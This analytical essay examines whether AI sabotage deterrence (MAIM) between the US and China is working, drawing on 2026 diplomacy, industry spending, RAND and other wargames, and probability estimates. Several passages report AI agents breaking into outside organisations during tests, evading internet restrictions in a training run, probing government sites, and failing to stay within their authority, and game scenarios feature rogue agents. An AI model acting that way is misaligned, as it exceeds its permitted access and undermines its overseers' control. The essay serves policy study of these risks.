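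Trump's remarks suggest that he does not fear Chinese sabotage. Deterrence depends on what a leader expects, and a president who feared sabotage had little reason to tell Xi to his face that the United States was ahead and would accept no limits. In September, his stated reason for avoiding guardrails was to preserve the American lead. These remarks don't prove that he feels no restraint, because politicians often sound defiant while acting cautiously.

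In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the differences between the countries. Sharing test methods is a small step towards the transparency that Hendrycks wants, but neither government learns from it what the other's models can do.

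Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to the Chinese account, they agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described a further agreement to CNBC the next day, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Biden and Xi had accepted a narrower principle in November 2024, that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi asked the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The leaders planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

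All of this concerns how states use AI and handle accidents. Neither government has said that it raised the subject of automated AI research or discussed what might follow if one country attempted recursive self-improvement.

Experts who advise the official talks have proposed a different kind of red line. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published recommendations shortly before the September summit. Sisson would allow only humans to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

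These red lines forbid certain attacks, and MAIM depends on the possibility of attack. If the governments took Jiang's protection of energy systems to cover all cyberattacks, the power plant beside a datacenter would be a forbidden target. Sisson's rule is easier to reconcile with MAIM because it allows sabotage if a person orders it.

The new channel could eventually help MAIM by carrying a warning. A government worried about a rival's research could ask about it before acting. But the existing military hotline has a poor record. Chinese officials refused American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days or longer. A reply after such a delay might still come in time if the recursion lasted months and the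 warning came early.

### Spending

Companies are building AI infrastructure as though they have little fear of losing it. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, up 77 per cent in a year, according to a count reported by Tom's Hardware. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (June 2026), the historian Niall Ferguson wrote that the races between companies and between superpowers are barely controlled and that "the only constraints are financial and physical", a list that does not include fear of sabotage.

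Spending on chips is only moderate evidence against the default claim, because MAIM allows ordinary AI development. A company that expects to sell computing power to customers can rationally build a datacenter even if the threat of sabotage deters it from attempting a recursion.

Where and how companies build data centres is somewhat better evidence of whether they fear sabotage. At the price reported for the Emirati campus, a gigawatt site costs about $30 billion, so even a 10 per cent yearly chance of losing one would mean an expected loss of $3 billion a year. An owner who believed in that risk would spread the chips out or demand government protection, but American developers have kept concentrating them in very large sites. Iran did threaten the builders of the Stargate campus in the Emirates, who began redesigning it and kept building.

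### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies held back some of their work in 2026. The reasons they gave did not include the summit, although its timing alone might suggest a connection.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks and held its largest planned training run until 28 August. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

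OpenAI paused more of its work in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got around internet restrictions on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents in which agents had probed American government sites during the summer. The reports disagree about which incident mattered most, but both attribute the pause to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI later shelved a model that did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests.

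Each pause followed a specific failure, and the companies made resuming depend on better safeguards. This counts against the possibility that a foreign government had frightened them and they preferred not to admit it. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry in September to slow down, he proposed industry coordination, international cooperation and outside evaluators inside companies, none of which would protect a developer from sabotage.

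The pauses support one of Hendrycks's premises, that the danger of losing control can make even a leading developer hesitate. They also gave Beijing an unusually good opportunity to issue a warning, because American AI agents had just attacked a company without anyone ordering them to. But China responded publicly by accepting a channel for reporting incidents.

### Whether the deterrent is waiting for a trigger

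In their article for Time, Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine that China has overtaken American laboratories and reached "the cusp" of recursively improving superintelligence, and say that the United States might then threaten cyberattacks on Chinese datacenters. They expect Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to reason the same way. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise limit the threat to projects that a state perceives as imminent dangers to its survival. No project fits that description yet, so on this view the quiet of 2025 and 2026 is what the theory predicts.

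Abecassis accepts part of this, and recommends research into the circumstances, "not yet in effect", in which the United States or China would resort to deterrence. IAPS states the descriptive version of MAIM as a prediction that the United States "will not develop ASI unilaterally" because of threats or acts of sabotage. That prediction can be true even if no government has thought about the subject so far.

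McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, argued in 1983 that nuclear arsenals deter simply by existing, whatever officials say about using them. He called this existential deterrence. If the vulnerability of datacenters works the same way, American leaders will take it into account when the time comes, even if nobody threatens sabotage now. An early threat might do harm by pushing a developer to hide its work or by spoiling talks that could make the threat unnecessary.

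The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than it looks. Leaders know what a nuclear weapon does and which act would provoke its use. A developer considering a recursion has never seen a government attack an AI project for that reason, and does not know whether any government regards a recursion as a red line. Bundy's argument also explains only why leaders avoid nuclear war, which they already dreaded, whereas many AI developers are eager to automate their research.

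The defence explains the absence of sabotage much better than the absence of threats. A state that wants to deter a recursion should attack only when a project has started one or is about to, but it has to make the threat earlier, while the developer can still change its plans. The lack of threats would be unremarkable if nobody were trying to start a recursion, but in 2026 the leading developers have been publicly reporting their progress towards one.

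OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system for well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the company's priorities. OpenAI intends to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic said in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

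These reports describe something short of a recursion, which would need no human researchers. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed still needed a person to intervene. Anthropic used its own models to judge how much work those models led, and both companies may gain from an impressive figure. So the defence is right that the trigger Hendrycks describes has not yet occurred.

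But the trigger may be close enough for a warning to be useful. Anthropic's share rose from 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. If that rise followed the S-shaped curve common in the spread of new technology, the share would pass 90 per cent by about February 2027. Two figures cannot establish such a curve, and the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first. The calculation shows only that a government that wants to deter this development cannot safely assume it has years to say so.

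A deterrent could exist despite Beijing's public silence. Beijing may have warned Washington privately, may be waiting for its own intelligence services to confirm the companies' claims, or may regard those claims as advertising. An analyst might, for example, start out thinking it equally likely that an untriggered deterrent exists and that none does. If she judged that the silence so far had a 70 per cent chance with a deterrent and a 95 per cent chance without one, it would lower her estimate that the deterrent exists from 50 per cent to about 42 per cent. Silence from rivals after a developer openly ran a recursion would be stronger evidence. If she put the chance of that silence at 20 per cent with a deterrent and still 95 per cent without one, her estimate would fall from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent.

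Several future observations would separate the two explanations better than today's quiet does.

| What to watch | If the deterrent exists but is untriggered | If it does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's response when a developer says that AI does most of its research | Warnings, demands for inspection, or mild sabotage | More spending, theft, chip controls or general criticism |
| The agenda of the US-China dialogue | Automated research and limits on it | Accidents, testing methods and military uses |
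| What developers do as they approach full automation | They delay it or seek foreign acceptance of it, citing the danger of attack | They continue, and add security |
| Officials' memoirs and declassified records | Advisers weighed foreign sabotage when deciding how far to go | Foreign sabotage appears as an ordinary security problem |

If a recursion went ahead because rivals failed to notice it, that would also count against the default claim, since the theory requires them to notice. Ordinary hacking of AI companies would not help decide between the explanations, because states would do it whichever was correct.

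The defence that nothing has yet triggered the deterrent also needs a time limit. If the red line is always a little beyond whatever developers have just done, the absence of threats or interference can never count against the theory. Hendrycks has given a usable line, the start of a recursion, and OpenAI has given March 2028 as the date for something close to it. If a company reaches that line by then and no rival has threatened or interfered with it, the defence will no longer hold.

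## War games and probability estimates

No government has yet had to decide what to do about a rival's intelligence recursion, but people have rehearsed similar decisions in tabletop exercises. Teams play governments or companies, and a moderator tells them the result of each choice. Sabotage by a team shows that it is willing to attack, but an exercise gives evidence of deterrence only if a team gives up a project for fear of attack.

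### Games with several teams

Academics have been developing a game called Intelligence Rising since 2019. Players act as government leaders and company executives while AI becomes more powerful, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), the game's developers describe patterns that facilitators noticed over 43 games in four years. Teams commonly hack one another, mostly to spy. They often reach "radically transformative AI" at about the same time, which leaves several of them powerful. Governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying such a system.

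MAIM predicts the military action, though "sometimes" is a facilitator's impression and not a count. The simultaneous finishes fit the theory less well, because several teams still finished despite widespread hacking. Also, if rivals usually finish together, none of them gains the monopoly that is supposed to provoke an attack.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a war game in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The team chose to slow China's whole industry, as real US export controls do.

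In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis draws on two other exercises. One is Superintelligence Rising, and the other accompanies AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In both, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly. The projects slowed but continued, which Abecassis calls a stable dynamic. He had not yet come across a game in which unrestricted espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes could halt AI development, though he warns that his sample is limited.

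If real governments behaved like these players, MAIM would be right that they would sabotage each other but wrong that they would show restraint. Each side would treat sabotaging the other, and being sabotaged, as a routine part of the competition. The situation would be stable in that neither had reason to change course, but both countries would still be heading for superintelligence.

The finding depends heavily on the moderators, because they decide what an attack achieves. A moderator who thinks developers can restore a saved model will rule that tampering delays them by a few weeks, while one who thinks tampering goes unnoticed may rule that it ruins the model. The players' willingness to sabotage is therefore better evidence than the failure of their sabotage, which partly reflects an assumption about s, the chance that an attack works. The finding also depends on how many games Abecassis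 saw. If sabotage halted projects in 26 per cent of games, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of seeing no halt in ten games.

The AI 2027 scenario contains a similar episode. After China steals an American model, the president orders cyberattacks on China's main AI project, but they do little immediate damage because China has isolated and hardened the site. The same group produced the scenario and the exercise, so the scenario is not independent support for what Abecassis saw.

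One player's account of an AI exercise describes a more drastic attack, in which conventional missiles destroyed datacenters and much of the world's computing power. Taiwan, already the largest source of new AI chips, immediately became more important because a month of its output was now larger relative to the computing power that remained. An attack on datacenters can therefore shift the contest to the factories that make replacement chips.

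### RAND's simulated crisis meetings

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. Players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president in an emergency. A simulated national security adviser leads the meeting while the players discuss a scripted crisis, consider options from their staff and recommend what the president should do. Four of the scenarios bear on MAIM.

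| Scenario | Games | What the script contained |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China begins a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says that it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | A new Chinese AI system closes the software flaws that American spies rely on. Cyberattacks then hit the United States and Taiwan |
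| Societal Warfare | 7 | A Chinese influence campaign exploits American anger about AI and escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack |

The players in all four games were American policymakers, and everyone else's actions, including China's, were scripted. The games can therefore show how people in Washington might respond to a Chinese project or attack, but not whether an American threat would restrain China.

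In Two Moonshots, the players did have something on their own side to restrain, a company that claimed to have reached AGI. Players disagreed over whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that bypassed the government's usual procedures, according to *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Others worried more about AI's threat to humanity than about falling behind China, and were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players often recommended more capital investment and looser energy regulation to help American companies.

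So some players were prepared to hold back. But the considerations that Predd and colleagues list in their takeaways are crisis stability and the safety of humanity, not fear that China would sabotage the American company. A short summary may omit what a few players said, but if that fear had restrained the committee, it should have been prominent in the discussion.

The Cyber Surprise games produced the clearest support for sabotage. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* summarises RAND's report on six sessions held in 2025 with RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior national-security officials. In the scenario, American intelligence discovers a Chinese system called LING MAO that automates much of software engineering, including the repair of vulnerabilities. The United States begins to lose its access to Chinese networks, and over the next week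 cyberattacks strike its manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Taiwan suffers similar attacks as a typhoon approaches.

Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or to use the remaining access before it disappeared. Others raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it", because they feared a lasting shift in the balance of power. But they lacked reliable intelligence on what LING MAO could do or how far comparable American models had advanced. They also did not know whether the attacks came from the Chinese state, an AI beyond its operators' control or someone else exploiting the confusion.

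This is good evidence that experienced people can quickly talk themselves into sabotage on poor information, which makes a high value of w, the rival's willingness to attack, more plausible than the nuclear record suggests. But the script made sabotage unusually attractive. Attacks on the United States had already begun, so a response looked like self-defence, and the option of sabotage was about to expire. A government watching a foreign laboratory gradually approach automated research would have neither of these reasons to act.

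Sabotage is also a weaker deterrent when the option can expire. The Americans lost their access because the rival's AI had become good at finding flaws. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worried that covert means might fail just as a project became dangerous, and the players' reaction shows that this could make a government less patient. A state that expects to lose its means of sabotage has reason to use them early, before any agreed red line is crossed. That would make an attack more likely without giving the builder more reason for restraint, since the builder might be attacked anyway.

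In the Societal Warfare games, Americans were the victims of something close to a maiming attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report describes seven two-hour games played between June 2025 and April 2026 by former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. The attacks combined protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack, and the players struggled to decide in time who was responsible or how to respond. RAND concludes that ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber responses may not be enough against such a campaign.

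Such confusion protects a saboteur from retaliation but, as with covert tampering, keeps the attack from working as a warning. The attacks are not evidence of how Beijing would act, because RAND scripted them. Attribution was also a central need in the Robot Insurgency games, according to RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on that scenario, although the attackers there were AI agents. RAND also includes Cyber Surprise in an *Infinite Potential* report on loss of control, which pools 26 games across five scenarios.

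RAND has designed another game, Breakwater, around almost exactly the question that MAIM raises. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) examines when competitors in the AI race might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND published it on 29 April 2026, when its researchers had only begun playing the game, and describes its findings from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. Breakwater could become the best experimental evidence on MAIM, but so far these findings are weak evidence for or against it.

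Tsunami, an earlier RAND game with a wider subject, has players explore how national leaders might develop AGI and absorb it into their societies under economic, military and cultural pressure. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) presents lessons on how to design such games and how states might behave.

### Delaney's estimate

In his review of MAIM, which IAPS published in December 2025, Oscar Delaney gives his own probabilities for the theory's premises.

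1. China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He puts this at about 70 per cent.
2. If so, China will attack, and the attacks will delay American AI development by at least six months. He puts this at about 60 per cent.
3. If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. He puts this at about 60 per cent.

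He defines disempowerment as the Communist Party losing power or China ceasing to be a great power. He expects China to become more aware of AI in the coming years. He thinks the strategic case for attacking is strong but hard for institutions to act on, and that Washington would very much want to avoid a major war.

Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25 per cent. Delaney says that he takes the premises as "largely independent", but the calculation does not need this. For any three events, the chance that all of them happen is

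P(1 and 2 and 3) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2).

Delaney's second and third figures are conditional, so they should already account for any connection between the premises. For example, China will be less inclined to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Delaney notes this, and his 60 per cent for the second premise has to allow for it.

His figures imply four possible outcomes.

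| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it, but no attack causes a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| An attack causes the delay and the United States presses on | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| An attack causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

By Delaney's own definition of the second premise, the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months is 42 per cent, the sum of the last two rows, because the delay occurs in both. He gives it as 25 per cent, but that is the chance that the delay occurs and the United States then gives way.

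The probability of the whole chain is sensitive to modest disagreements about its three premises. Someone who rated every premise ten points lower than Delaney would arrive at 15 per cent, or at 39 per cent if they rated every premise ten points higher. Someone who gave all three premises the same probability would need to put each at about 80 per cent to think the chain more likely than not, since that yields 51 per cent. With 50 per cent for each, the result is 13 per cent.

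Evidence from engineering and history bears most directly on the second premise, because it combines China's willingness to attack with the attack's chance of success. A figure of 60 per cent could mean that China is 75 per cent likely to try and that a serious attempt is 80 per cent likely to cause the delay. In the earlier example of a three-month training run, a six-month delay would require the attacker to disable two-thirds of the developer's compute before the run began. If China were only one-third likely to try, which is consistent with the nuclear cases, the final figure would fall to 14 per cent even if every attack succeeded.

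Delaney's list of possible attacks runs from cyberattacks, through hired criminals cutting fibre-optic cables, repeated assassinations of leading researchers and conventional missile strikes, to nuclear explosions, either on AI infrastructure or high above the country to destroy electronics across a continent. He thinks the attacks at the top of the list are far more likely than those at the bottom. A six-month delay is therefore a demanding threshold, because the attacks China is most likely to choose are the least likely to cause one.

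None of this measures whether a deterrent exists today. The estimate is about the future, and most of the success it describes is not deterrence. Strategists distinguish deterrence, which keeps a state from starting something, from compellence, which makes it stop something it has begun. In Delaney's fourth outcome, the United States races, is attacked and then stops, which is compellence after deterrence has failed.

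MAIM would succeed most clearly if the United States expected an attack and so never raced. Delaney recognises this possibility, writing that if Washington thought attacks and its own retreat very likely, its best strategy might be not to race visibly at all. But his second premise counts only actual attacks that cause a delay. If the United States were deterred from the outset, that outcome would fall in the second row of the table, as a failure of the theory, so 25 per cent may understate how often MAIM would restrain the country.

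Delaney's figures can also go into the example of States A and B, if a six-month delay counts as stopping the project. The chance that B attacks and succeeds is then 42 per cent. With s still at 0.6, the chance r that B notices and acts is 0.7, and A's expected gain from racing is 0.58 × 50 − 0.7 × 30 = +8. With those invented payoffs, a state that shared Delaney's view of China would still race, even though it thought a damaging attack almost as likely as not.

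### What games and estimates can show

Rich Girven, who works on the RAND games, presents them as preparedness exercises rather than predictions. Girven also describes the reports on them as evidence of how people reason under extreme technological uncertainty, which is a fair account of their value. A game can reveal an argument that nobody had thought of, or how quickly a room of officials comes to favor sabotage, but it is hard to infer from this how often real governments would do the same.

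A small change in the rules can change what players do. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* reports an experiment in which AI systems played two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The two sides avoided war when they chose their own aims, and again after the experimenters gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. When the experimenters then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The experimenters ran each version only a few times, and they say that they cannot tell whether the objective explains why their results differ from earlier studies. People may also behave differently from AI players. Still, designers of AI exercises make the same kind of choice. A team told to win the race, or given a script in which AGI brings lasting dominance, starts with much of the motive that the theory assumes.

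According to War on the Rocks, wargames are usually run only a few times and with uncontrolled variables, mainly because they are expensive. Cyber Surprise had six sessions, which leaves a wide margin of error. Even if the true chance of a recommendation to sabotage LING MAO were only 60 per cent, all six sessions would end with that recommendation about one time in 20.

A game could test deterrence directly. Separate teams would play the two countries, and in a randomly chosen half of the games, the trailing team would threaten to attack a recursion. The experimenters would compare how often the leading team held back from a recursion when it was threatened and when it was not. They would need about 40 games of each kind to reliably detect a rise from 30 to 60 per cent. RAND's hundreds of simulations suggest that this is feasible, although former senior officials are harder to recruit than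 students. The designers would still have to decide how well sabotage works, and the players would still know that the attacks were not real.

An estimate such as Delaney's is useful in a different way, because it makes disagreement precise. Someone who thinks 25 per cent is too high has to say which premise is too generous and by how much. But events may never show whether he was right. His estimate has no end date, successful sabotage may remain secret, and he points out that an American government could give in to Chinese pressure while saying that it had slowed down for its own safety reasons. Outsiders would then see a pause much like those at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Forecasters could instead answer a narrower question with a date and a public test, such as whether, by the end of 2028, either government will officially accuse the other of damaging an AI project.
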